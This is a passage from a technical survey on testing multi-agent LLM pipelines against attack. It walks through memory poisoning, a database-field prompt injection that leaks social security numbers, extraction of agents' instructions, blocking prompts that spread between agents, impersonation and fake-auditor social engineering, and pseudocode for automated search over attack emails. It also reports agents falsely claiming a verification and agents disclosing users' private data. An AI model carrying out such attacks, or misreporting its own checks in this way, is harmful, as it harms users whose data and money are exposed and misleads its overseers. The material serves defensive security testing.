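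With an empty memory, the attack worked in 62% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers started with six legitimate memories, two of them about the first patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. They think the legitimate memories crowded out the false ones for GPT-4o-mini. Llama seems to have stored the false notes but followed the correct examples. Raising the number of malicious messages from two to four made little difference. Retrieving ten memories for each question instead of three raised success to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama, because the retrieved memories again included the false ones.

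This test was small, with one pair of patients and a memory that matched texts by counting single-character edits, not by meaning. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be harder still in real hospitals, where the memory would be far larger. MemPoison is evidence against relying on memory size, because its poisoned entry came first for more than 95% of queries containing the trigger even with 7,000 legitimate entries. Legitimate memories offer good protection when they compete with a false entry for the same ordinary question, but little when the attacker has tuned the entry to a phrase that no legitimate memory contains.

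An attack can also work without a trigger. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used three false records to change which tool an agent chose. In one scenario, the agent should examine a faulty server before taking drastic action, but the records lead it to shut the server down. One record looks like a technical fact, another like a report of a past incident and the last like company policy, so they appear to confirm one another. The attack's success rate fell to 43% as the store grew from 300 to 2,000 legitimate records. That is lower than MemPoison's rate, but it applies to ordinary queries.

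Zhang and colleagues also compared writing records directly into memory with delivering the same records through conversation. On average, conversation lowered the success rate by 9.9%. For the finished records, which were tuned in whole clauses, the rate fell only from 78.6% to 71.4%. For a version tuned word by word, it fell from 52.8% to 16.8% because the memory system's rewriting destroyed much of the attack. A tester who writes records directly into a database may therefore overestimate an ordinary user's power slightly or by a factor of three, depending on how the records are written.

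Filtering entries before they reached memory was a poor defence in the hospital study. Sunil and colleagues used a model to help score each candidate entry for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, and the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries with the highest possible score, and 54 of those were malicious.

For the invoice pipeline, the tester could play an employee who tells the Planner that a supplier has changed banks. The tester would then check whether the claim appears in the notebook, start a new task with a genuine invoice from that supplier, and record whether the Checker retrieves the claim and whether the Payer uses the new account. The notebook should contain a realistic amount of earlier business, since an empty one would make the attack look easier than it is. The tester would measure separately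 how long such an entry remains dangerous.

### Is inside access a fair assumption?

One can object that a tester who gives the attacker an agent has assumed the hard part. Suppose a company finds that a malicious Checker gets a false invoice paid in 80 of 100 runs (an illustrative figure). The company still doesn't know how likely it is to lose money in this way, because

P(loss) = P(breach) × P(loss | breach),

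and the test estimates only the last term. If the chance that someone tampers with the Checker in a given year is one in a thousand, the chance of a loss by this route is 0.08%. If it is one in ten, the chance is 8%. Attacking the pipeline a hundred more times won't tell the company which is closer to the truth, since the answer depends on the vendor and on how the company chooses vendors.

The usual reply is that such tests measure containment, meaning how much harm the rest of the system prevents after a breach. A company can't do much about a vendor's honesty, but it can decide what a rented agent may approve and whether the payment tool checks the account. To compare how well two designs contain a breach, the tester can give the attacker the same agent in both and count how often the attacker gets money out. The objection holds for rates that readers might mistake for the risk of an attack,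 such as the 93% for altered messages in a chain, but it is much weaker against a comparison of designs.

Tests that start from a compromised agent can also show what an outsider could do. When an honest Reader believes a poisoned email and writes a false note, the other agents are in much the same position as if the Reader were malicious. Triedman and colleagues' fake error message was passed on by an honest agent in this way. A tester who controls everything the Reader writes can therefore cover many possible emails. If the payment tool blocks payments to any account that isn't in a protected register, even a fully malicious Reader can't get money sent to a new account, so neither can an outsider who emails the Reader.

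The inference applies only when the attack fails, since a malicious Reader's success doesn't show that an email could produce the same note. It is also much more reliable when a fixed rule stopped the attack. If the attack failed because the Checker judged the note suspicious, a better-written note might have worked.

### One benchmark for several entry levels

Entry points are hard to compare across studies because the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines several entry points in one benchmark. It covers education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with a team of four agents for each field. It has 300 attack cases, ten for each of six attack types in each field, and 100 harmless tasks. The researchers ran it on ten models.

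| Entry level | Attack type | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Direct prompt injection | Adds an instruction to the user's request |
| Prompt | Impersonation | Claims that the request comes from someone in authority |
| Environment | Indirect prompt injection | Adds an instruction to what a tool or outside source returns |
| Agent | Byzantine agent | Makes one agent give false or nonsensical output |
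| Agent | Colluding agents | Makes agents work together towards a harmful goal |
| Agent | Contradicting agents | Makes two agents with similar jobs give conflicting answers |

The benchmark also varies how the agents work together. In one configuration, an orchestrator plans the work and assigns each step. In another, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in the third they decide among themselves who goes next. A tester can therefore repeat an attack and change only how the agents are organised. The harmless tasks also matter, because a pipeline that refuses everything would resist every attack. Kavathekar and colleagues account for this by combining safety and usefulness in a single score.

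Comparisons between entry levels need more care because the attackers have different levels of access. In both kinds of prompt injection, the benchmark gives the agents an extra tool made for the attack. For direct injection, the attack succeeds when an agent calls that tool. The sender of a malicious email can't normally install tools in a company's pipeline, so even the environment-level cases include some inside access. The agent-level attacks rewrite an agent's instructions, which requires even more access. A higher success rate at the agent level could simply reflect the attacker's greater access.

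TAMAS is therefore better for comparing models or configurations under the same attack than for ranking entry points by danger. Its six attack types leave out messages altered in transit and poisoned long-term memory, so a tester would have to add those cases. Each attack has ten cases per field, so one changed outcome moves the attack's rate in that field by ten percentage points.

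## Attack objectives and how success is checked

A tester has to decide what the attacker wants and how to recognise when an attack has achieved it. TAMAS counts a direct injection as successful if an agent calls a test-only tool. Such a call is easy to record, but a real attacker wants something else, such as to steal money or data, or to stop a rival's pipeline.

Harmful text is a poor measure of whether an attack achieved these aims. The invoice fraud requires none, and the Planner can truthfully tell the user at the end that the supplier's invoice was processed. An agent may also write something alarming that no other agent acts on. Yang and colleagues point out that a pipeline can leak private data, misuse delegated authority or lose the independence of its agents while its final answer looks correct. Of the 44 evaluations in their audit, 20 used full records of the run, 20 used individual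 agents' messages or actions, and only two relied on the final output alone.

### Seven kinds of failure

Yang and colleagues sort the consequences of attacks into seven families. Two of the families concern group decisions, which the invoice pipeline doesn't make, so those rows use a hypothetical version in which the company has three Checkers and pays when two approve. The last column gives the number of works the survey lists as primary evidence for the kind of attack that leads most directly to each failure. Some works count in several rows.

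| Failure | A concrete objective in the invoice pipeline | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from the first agent | An instruction from one email still influences the Checker after the company has deleted the email | 11 |
| Lost independence | Two Checkers coordinate their votes through a code in their comments | 13, shared with the next row |
| Corrupted group decision | One malicious Checker persuades another to approve a false invoice | 13, shared with the row above |
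| Redirected goal | The Planner, told to pay invoices when they fall due, starts paying one supplier early every week | None direct, 4 related |
| Leak between agents | A supplier's bank details reach an agent or outsider with no right to them | 11 |
| Authority beyond its scope | An approval for one invoice leads to the payment of another | 10 |
| Denial of service | One email keeps the agents passing a task in circles until payments are late | 1 |

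The second and third rows are easy to confuse. A group decision is corrupted only when the attacker changes the result. If two Checkers lose their independence, the vote may still come out right, but the company believes it has two opinions when it has one. This can happen without collusion, for example if both Checkers run on the same model or rely on the same poisoned source.

The evidence for redirected goals is thin partly because the failure is hard to define. A study has to specify the protected objective and when a deviation from it becomes unauthorised. Lower accuracy or a changed line of reasoning doesn't count as a redirected goal. Similarly, a slowdown counts as denial of service only if one attack has degraded the service that other agents receive. In the survey's coding, about two thirds of the 44 evaluations cover redirected goals and over a third cover denial of service, so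 a benchmark may well list one of these risks without having demonstrated the failure.

### A leak behind a harmless question

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, attacked a pipeline that answers questions about a company's staff. An orchestrator can call an agent that queries the database in SQL and a notification agent that sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. If the user lacks the necessary privileges, the SQL agent can't read the private table or even learn that it exists. The attacker lacks them, so the attack has to work through someone who has them:

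1. The attacker writes an instruction into a text field of the public table.
2. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The SQL agent reads the field while looking for the answer and follows the instruction to fetch the social security numbers.
4. Its reply tells the orchestrator that someone must send the numbers to an outside address.
5. The orchestrator gives this task to the notification agent, which sends the email.

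The access control works as designed during the attack, since the user was allowed to read the private table. Naik and colleagues don't specify how the attacker gets the text into the database, but they suggest the attacker could be a junior employee who can add records, or a customer whose complaint the company's software files automatically.

An attack counted as successful only if the exact numbers arrived at the attacker's address, and a leak to the wrong address counted as a failure. The researchers wrote ten attack texts, each in one version that named the private table and one that didn't. With three database sizes, five user questions and ten repeats, this came to 3,000 runs per model. When the attacker didn't know the private table's name, a leak took this many queries on average:

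| Model | 5 rows per table | 20 rows | 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |

Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the database's structure offers little protection, but for GPT-4.1, knowing the structure cut the number of queries to between 17 and 23. They also report that every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack, though for o4-mini the evidence is a single leak in 3,000 runs. A test that stops at 100 rows also provides little evidence about production databases.

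Whether Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data depended on the attack's objective. It leaked nothing in the email attack, and Naik and colleagues guess that its safety training covered suspicious email addresses. In a version of the pipeline without the notification agent, the attack text told the SQL agent to copy the private data into the public table instead. The model then leaked about once in 78 queries on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones.

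Attack success also depended more on which model read the poisoned field than on which model was the orchestrator. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, the email attack succeeded once in every six to nine queries. GPT-4.1-mini had reworded the instruction, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious original. With the roles reversed, no attack succeeded unless it named the private table.

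Even a low leak rate can matter. Naik and colleagues calculate that at one leak per 500 queries, a company of 100 people who each make one query a day could lose data within five days. The chance of at least one leak in those 500 queries is 1 − (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 63%. But every query would have to come from a privileged user and touch the poisoned record, so a leak would probably take longer in a real company.

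### Copying a pipeline through its front door

Some attackers want the pipeline itself. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the attacker is an ordinary user who wants to learn how many agents there are, how they connect, and what instructions and tools each one has. The attacker sees only the last agent's answer, so anything an earlier agent discloses has to survive the rest of the journey. The researchers write the chance of success for one agent as a product:

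P(extraction) = P(the query reaches the agent) × P(the agent discloses the information) × P(the information survives to the final answer).

The MASLeak attack has three parts. The first tells every agent to repeat the whole query, the second asks for the information, and the third provides a form to fill in, with an invented example from the pipeline's field. The form gives later agents a reason to keep what earlier agents wrote. Attacks designed for a single model mostly focus on the second part, asking for the information. Four of these, adapted for pipelines, scored between 0.01 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while MASLeak scored 0.74 with GPT-4o-mini.

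The researchers generated 810 pipelines of three to six agents for software, finance and medicine. With GPT-4o, the attack counted the agents almost perfectly (a score of 0.99) and recovered most of the connections (0.90), but it identified the tools less often (0.57). It scored higher on chains than on trees. Its overall score was 0.79 on ten public CrewAI applications that the researchers ran themselves, and 0.81 on ten applications that doctoral students built for the study on Coze, a commercial platform.

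The overall score is the average of seven measures, including the similarity in meaning between the recovered and the real instructions, so it is not a success rate in the usual sense. The attack scored 0.80 on a CrewAI application that writes job postings, although it identified none of the application's tools. The abstract gives an average attack success rate of 87% for instructions, but this appears to be GPT-4o's average similarity. The attack recovered the agents' general instructions word for word in 72% of cases and their task instructions in 80%. A company worried about a trade secret in one agent's instructions should search the output for that secret.

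Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use MASLeak to prepare other attacks, because many of them require knowledge of the agents and tools. They didn't test this.

### Blocking that spreads

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack meant to stop agents from working. The prompt makes an agent repeat the same useless response and pass the instruction on to its neighbours. An agent counts as blocked once it produces nothing else. The prompt sounds harmless, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not help much.

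In each trial, the researchers gave the prompt to one randomly chosen agent and measured the share of agents that ended up blocked. They ran ten trials per setting with the frameworks AutoGen and Camel, and compared CORBA with a plain instruction to repeat the last action 100 times and ask other agents to do the same. When the agents used GPT-4o-mini in AutoGen and could all read every message, CORBA blocked 100% of the agents in a group of three, 84% in a group of five and 79% in a group of ten, compared with 100%, 80% and 52% for the plain instruction. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, the plain instruction blocked 74% of the agents in a group of five, while CORBA blocked 22%.

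CORBA's advantage was clearer when agents could talk only to certain others. Across chains, cycles, trees, stars and random networks, it blocked between 57% and 98% of the agents, more than the plain instruction did with every model and structure. The share of blocked agents peaked fastest in stars, in about four turns.

The share of blocked agents is a useful measure of how far an attack spreads but a weak measure of lost service. An average of 79% in groups of ten could mean that about eight agents stopped in every trial, or that all ten stopped in most trials and none in the rest. The agents in these tests were also talking freely, so they had no deadline to miss. In the invoice pipeline, blocking only the Payer, 25% of the agents, would stop every payment. Blocking only the Reader would affect the same share, but the company could still pay the invoices already in the notebook. Yang and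 colleagues count CORBA as the only direct evidence for denial of service in their survey, although Malla and Siby's circular handoffs, described earlier, also crashed runs.

### From an objective to a check

To turn an objective into a check, the tester names the property to protect, the state that must never occur and the evidence that would show it. For the invoice pipeline, four checks might look like this:

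| Protected property | Forbidden state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes only to approved accounts | A completed transfer to any other account | The test bank's payment record |
| Suppliers' bank details stay inside the company | An outgoing message that contains an account number | A message in a mailbox that the tester controls |
| Payments above 5,000 euros have a manager's signature | Unsigned transfers for one invoice that add up to more than 5,000 euros | Payment records, added up by invoice |
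| The company pays valid invoices on time | A valid invoice unpaid after its due date | Payment records and due dates |

The third check adds up the transfers to catch payments split into instalments. The evidence should come from somewhere the agents can't edit, so not from the shared notebook, where any agent could write that a payment had failed. Before each run, the tester resets the notebook and the test bank so that an earlier attack can't cause a later success. The tester should also run the checks on ordinary invoices, where a forbidden state would point to a mistake in the check or a pipeline fault that occurs without an attack.

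### State checks and judges

VERA, a testing framework described in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, July 2026), builds such checks automatically. Each test case has a harmful goal, a starting state and a verifier, a short program that checks whether the harm occurred. For a test of password theft, the starting state might include an email that contains a password. The agent works in a sealed environment with real email, code-hosting and payment software, while a second model plays the attacker for up to ten turns.

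The verifier uses the evidence that is hardest to fake. It checks the final state of the environment if that can settle the question, and otherwise the record of tool calls. It relies on the agent's reply only when the harm lies in the text itself, such as a disclosed password. Feng and colleagues chose this order because an agent may claim to have refused after it has already made the harmful call, or claim to have complied when nothing has changed, and because a recorded tool call can still fail. In the invoice pipeline, the verifier would therefore give the bank's record more weight than the Payer's request for a transfer, and the request more weight than the Payer's report to the user.

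Feng and colleagues ran 1,600 cases on OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code, each tested as a single agent. Attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker controlled the user's messages and in 93.9% when the attacker could also alter tool results. The agents completed only 70.5% of the legitimate tasks. The researchers explain that a legitimate task must meet several conditions, while an attack needs only one harmful effect. They also treat the gap between 70.5% and 90.6% as a measure of what the adaptive attacker adds, but that inference is unsound if the two figures use different success conditions.

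If the attacking model reports that it has failed, VERA records a failure without running the verifier, so it can miss harm that the attacker didn't notice. A tester can avoid this by checking the state after every run. A language model writes the verifier programs, which give consistent verdicts but also repeat any mistakes.

The alternative is to have a language model read the record of a run and judge it. The closest evidence on how well this works is a side experiment in which Feng and colleagues used ready-made safety classifiers to label VERA's runs. Llama Guard 3 labelled 44% of them correctly, AgentDoG 49% and Qwen3Guard 67%. After training on VERA's own data, Qwen3Guard reached 93%, but only 62% on a separate benchmark. A large general-purpose model with access to the company's policies might do better than these specialised classifiers, but it would still read the attacker's text,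 which could mislead it too.

A judge is more useful when a fixed rule can't describe the forbidden state. OMNI-LEAK's exact comparison would miss a leak of half the list of social security numbers, or of the whole list if it were encoded. An approval might also mislead without containing a false statement. For such cases, a tester could have a model flag suspicious runs and a person confirm them. The state checks could still cover payments and other recorded actions.

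Two state checks with the same name can also measure different things. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) counts a leak whenever a registered secret appears in a pipeline's final output, which happened in 71.2% of tasks in an undefended pipeline of four agents. Emailing the secret to an outsider wouldn't count unless the final output also contained it, while OMNI-LEAK counts only the email. Tapwal and colleagues argue that ordinary collaboration is enough to cause leaks, partly because the rate hardly changed with the pressure in the prompt (70% at the lowest level and 74% at the highest). This is plausible, but all 2,000 tasks came from an adversarial benchmark, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday work.

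### Why success rates don't compare

Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations in their audit calculate an attack success rate, but over different units and with different conditions for success. A 60% rate may therefore describe different events in two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues propose that researchers use names such as per-agent, per-message and per-run rate, and state which event they counted and how they verified it. In these terms, OMNI-LEAK gives the inverse of a per-run rate, CORBA gives a per-agent rate, and MASLeak's overall score would need another name.

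A single set of tests can produce very different success rates, depending on which step counts as success. Suppose the company runs the invoice pipeline 100 times, each with one poisoned email and three handoffs (all figures are illustrative). The Reader's note contains the attacker's bank account in 40 runs. The Planner repeats the account in its task for the Checker in 30 of these, and the Checker's approval includes it in 10 of those 30. The Payer requests the transfer in all 10, but the bank rejects two, so the money reaches the attacker in 8 runs.

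| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per message: the message contains the attacker's account | (40 + 30 + 10) / 300 | 27% |
| Per agent: the agent passes on or uses the account | (40 + 30 + 10 + 10) / 400 | 23% |
| Per run: at least one message contains the account | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Per run: the attacker receives the money | 8 / 100 | 8% |

A paper could report any of these four rates as the attack success rate, but only the last is the end-to-end success rate for an attacker who wants money. The per-message rate is more than three times as high, and it depends on how the developer arranges the work. If the agents sent three extra messages per run that never mentioned an account, the per-message rate would fall from 27% to 13%, but the company would lose just as much money.

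The choice of unit can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is. Suppose the attacker sends ten poisoned emails during one weekly run, and each has an independent 8% chance of producing a payment. The rate per email is 8%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. Independence is a generous assumption, since the Reader may treat similar emails alike, and one success might alert the company before the next payment.

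## Red-teaming by hand

In manual red-teaming, people write the attacks themselves, read the agents' responses and decide what to try next. They make far fewer attempts than a program can, but they can change the attack or its objective when an agent does something unexpected.

### From scope to report

The testers first agree with the system's owner on what they may attack, which people and outside services they must not affect, and who can stop the agents. For the invoice pipeline, the owner would provide a copy with a test bank, a test mailbox and a notebook full of realistic entries.

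Next, the testers map the agents, their tools and their permissions. They also need to mark which of these details an attacker could find out. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of attacks by the company's AI Red Team on deployed agents. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the system's design or abilities, which the testers could often get just by asking the system. If an attack relies on a detail that the tester took from the owner's diagram and that no outsider could have obtained, the result applies only to an attacker with inside knowledge.

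The testers then choose a position and an objective. Suppose one of them plays an outsider who can send a single email, sees no reply and wants money to reach an unapproved account. The log of the first day might look like this (all results are invented):

| Attempt | What the tester changed | What happened | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email mentions a new bank account | The Reader's note leaves the account out | Reader |
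| 2 | The account appears next to the order number | The Reader records the account as unconfirmed, and the Checker withholds approval | Checker |
| 3 | A second email, apparently from the accounts department, confirms the account | The Reader marks the account as confirmed, and the Payer transfers the money | Test bank |

After the first attempt, writing something more persuasive for the Checker would not have helped, because the Reader had never passed the account on. The third attempt succeeded, but it required an attacker who can send two emails, so the tester has to record the success and change the threat model.

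For each attempt, the tester keeps the exact input, the notebook's starting contents, the model versions and role instructions, every message and tool call, and the bank's record.

To reproduce the finding, the tester resets the system and repeats the third attempt unchanged. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 fresh runs (again illustrative), the attack works, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. The tester doesn't count the original success among the 3, because this attack was selected for having worked. The final report gives the attacker's position, the path through the agents, the verified effect, the number of failed attempts and the result of the fresh runs.

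If people have to approve some actions, they should take part in the test. Microsoft's team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other kind of failure. They wore reviewers down with repeated requests, manipulated systems that did not always ask for approval, and split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Microsoft gives no counts, so the ranking is the team's judgement. For the invoice pipeline, a colleague could play the manager who approves large payments, without knowing which requests come from an attack.

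### Attacks on a network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model and acted for a person, and these people had different interests. No orchestrator assigned the agents' work. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without a request. The agents posted in a forum, sent private messages, scheduled meetings, traded goods and paid one another. They also voted on one another's contributions, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, they had built up weeks of conversations and reputations.

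In the first attack, one agent received a private message framed as a relay game, with instructions to send back private data from its owner's wallet, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. This used more than 100 model calls, billed to the agents' owners. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that such messages had passed through more than 100 agents, but the figures in the original account are six agents and more than 100 calls. The test shows that the message could spread without further help from the attacker, but estimating how far it would usually spread would take repeated runs from different starting points.

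The second attack was a smear campaign. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that had posted it wrote 108 of them. Others invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the forum linked them to the attack. But Microsoft Research doesn't say how many comments an ordinary post attracted or how many of the 42 agents the attacker had nudged, so it is hard to judge how much the agents amplified the claim on their own.

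The third was a Sybil attack, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a single agent posing as many distinct parties. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, and each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit. Each message named the other two senders as people who could confirm it, so a victim who tried to verify the claim would only be asking the attacker again. One victim named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own permanent instructions. A third victim reported that it had already completed the verification, although the system's logs showed no sign of this. Some agents refused, and one objected that several senders saying the same thing did not amount to a credential.

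Microsoft Research says that many agents complied but doesn't give a number. It also reports no test in which a single account made the same request, so some victims might have believed one auditor as readily as three.

In the fourth case, the attacker wanted personal data that a user had entrusted to their agent, but never contacted the user or that agent. Instead, the attacker told a second agent that it was the first agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about its setup and report back. The second agent wrote its own friendly introduction and expanded the request into a questionnaire, which removed all signs of the attacker. Over five messages, the first agent disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. An investigator who read only the first agent's messages would have blamed the second agent. The trace therefore has to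 connect messages across agents, including those that share no wording.

According to Microsoft Research, testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these attacks. This is right for the relay and the smear campaign, which consisted of agents reacting to one another. It is less clear for the other two, because a tester could send one agent a questionnaire, or three messages from invented auditors, and see what it discloses with no other agents running.

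A few agents also became more cautious without specific instructions. One began to warn others about suspicious content, though its instructions only told it in general terms to protect its user's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only a few agents. It also complicates the testing, because the earlier attacks had prompted the discussion that led to the manifesto, so attacks in the second week were tested on a different system from those in the first.

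### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers interact with six agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to break things. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, access to the chat service Discord, and a command line for installing and running programs. The agents could also set up email accounts and rewrite their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but most of the attacks came from other people.

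The paper describes eleven main cases, one of which took place after the two weeks, and five others in which the attack failed or the agents behaved better than expected. The table shows some of them.

| What the testers did | What happened | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret | It wiped its local email setup, but the email remained in the online mailbox | One |
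| Asked for whole emails instead of the social security number in them | The agent had refused to give the number alone, but now disclosed it with the rest | One |
| Sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB | The mail server stopped working | One |
| Adopted the owner's display name and opened a new private channel | The agent deleted its own memory and instruction files | One |
| Persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" that the attacker could edit | It removed people from the chat server and shared the document with another agent | One for the takeover, two for the spread |
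| Told two agents to keep answering each other | They exchanged messages for at least nine days | Two |
| Claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts | Two agents refused to help, but reinforced each other's faulty check | One for the faulty check, two for the false reassurance |

Eight of the eleven main cases could have happened with a single agent that had tools and people to talk to. These eight are failures of agents in a shared environment, and a tester should not count them as evidence about handoffs.

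In the constitution case, the agent saved a link to the document in its memory, and the attacker later edited the document to add "holidays" with special rules of behaviour. On one of these holidays, the agent tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to a second agent without being asked, which gave the attacker a possible route into that agent. Shapira and colleagues treat this as an extension of the attacker's control, but they don't report that the second agent obeyed the document.

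The last row of the table is a success, but the agents' way of checking the attacker's claim was weak. Both asked the owner on Discord, through the account that the attacker said was stolen, where an impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. One agent then described their agreement as "good redundancy", although both had relied on the same source. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering, and they agreed to be more careful. Agents that share judgements can therefore spread useful warnings as well as mistakes.

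The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens. More worryingly, one agent set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely. In an earlier attempt, an agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two.

The exercise also spread beyond the lab. One agent published its account of the deleted email on Moltbook, a public social network for agents, and an outside agent put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Running each agent on a separate machine could not prevent this, because the agents had real accounts elsewhere. Testers need to restrict outgoing messages as carefully as they restrict access to files.

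### What people contribute

Human red-teamers can invent new objectives during a test. One researcher noticed that an agent had named lab members in a public post without their consent. He complained, rejected each remedy as insufficient and demanded a larger one. The agent removed names from its memory, disclosed what it had deleted and then agreed to leave the server. The tactic worked because the complaint was partly justified and based on something the agent had done.

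Persistence also helps. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded. The agent detected the impersonation in the original channel because the user's permanent ID hadn't changed, but in a new private channel it had no record of the earlier suspicion and trusted the display name.

Human testers can also follow up on unexpected events. The looping test began when an owner thought two agents were stuck in an endless exchange and shut one down. A user had actually been prompting them every few messages, but the team then created such a loop on purpose. The agents' warning about the suspicious researcher led the team to test whether an agent would spread a false accusation. The agent emailed the accusation to its contacts. A program that recorded only whether the first request succeeded would have missed the warning.

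Shapira and colleagues suggest that simple social attacks may be a more immediate threat than technical ones. One of their agents resisted encoded instructions, commands hidden in an image and more than 14 variations on fake authority tags. But the social and technical attacks had different aims and testers, so the results are a reason to try both.

The choice of testers matters too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists *Agents of Chaos* among exercises by domain experts, who in this case were AI researchers. For the invoice pipeline, an accountant would know which irregularities staff usually let pass, and might think of frauds that an AI researcher wouldn't.

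### What manual exercises can't measure

Neither exercise provides a success rate, because neither write-up includes the number of attacks the testers tried. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate rates and did not document every failure. Their eleven main cases make up 69% of all sixteen, but this figure mostly reflects which cases they chose to describe.

Manual red-teaming also has limited coverage. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual work as slow, costly and hard to scale. The invoice pipeline has five outside entry points and four forbidden states, or 20 combinations. At half a day each (an illustrative figure), one tester would need ten working days to try every combination once, and the failed impersonations show that a single attempt proves little. Huang and colleagues add that people test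 only attacks they can imagine. Microsoft recommends checking coverage against a list of failure types, which helps testers notice neglected areas but not judge when they have tried hard enough.

Neither exercise was controlled enough to support comparisons. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents based on Kimi and those based on Claude were on different servers and faced different attacks, so the cases can't be used to rank the models. Most of the agents' actions followed human prompts, partly because the scheduling software was unreliable, so the exercise doesn't establish how they would behave unattended. On the Microsoft platform, the voting system may have helped the smear campaign, but nobody repeated the attack without votes to check.

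Each study also covers only one platform, and the relay attack involved only six agents. A company whose agents can't install software or rewrite their own instructions may be safe from some of these failures. The invoice pipeline has no forum or votes, so the smear campaign has no close counterpart there, but the fake auditors do, since two emails could vouch for the same false bank account. A tester can borrow that idea but would need new runs to measure how often it works.

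## Automated search for attack content

Once testers have chosen an entry point, a program can write attack texts for it and try hundreds of them. Suppose the testers of the invoice pipeline attack through the email that the Reader opens, and want money to reach an unapproved account. Their program needs a language model that writes emails, a copy of the pipeline and access to the test bank's record. It could work like this:

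```
history = a few starting emails and their scores
until the budget of runs is spent:
    propose: write a new email, guided by the best entries in history
    repeat several times:
        insert: reset the notebook and test bank, put the email in the mailbox
        run:    let all four agents finish the week's payments
        score:  record which agents passed the account on and whether the bank paid
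    revise: add the email and its scores to history
test the best emails again in fresh runs
```

The last line is necessary because the best of several hundred emails may owe its score partly to luck.

### Why feedback is scarce

Each attempt on a pipeline requires a complete run, whereas an attempt on a single model can be as short as one prompt and one reply. If the invoice pipeline took two minutes per run (an illustrative figure), 500 attempts would take almost 17 hours.

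Because results vary by chance, a search program can discard an attack that works. In the earlier illustration, a poisoned email led to a payment in 8 of 100 runs. A program that tried this email ten times would have about a 43% chance (0.92^10) of seeing no payment, and would then probably discard it. *AUTODOJO* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores an attack text by the number of different user requests in which it succeeds, since a single success could be an accident. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) repeated each search four times and tested every resulting text six times. Against GPT-5, its best search succeeded in only 4.7% of tests, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

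An outside attacker also can't see what the agents in the middle do. In the same illustration, the Reader's note contained the attacker's account in 40 runs, but the money arrived in only 8 of them. To the attacker, the other 32 look the same as runs in which the Reader ignored the email. The testers can read every handoff and use them to guide the search, as long as they report that a real attacker would have needed a similar pipeline to practise on.

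A language model can also estimate how close an attempt came, but its scores may be poor. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read an agent's first response and judge whether the agent was following the attacker. When the target was the small model Qwen3-4B, only 52% of the attacks that the judge counted as successes had actually succeeded. For the invoice pipeline, searching each message for the account number would be more reliable.

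### Gradients or a language model

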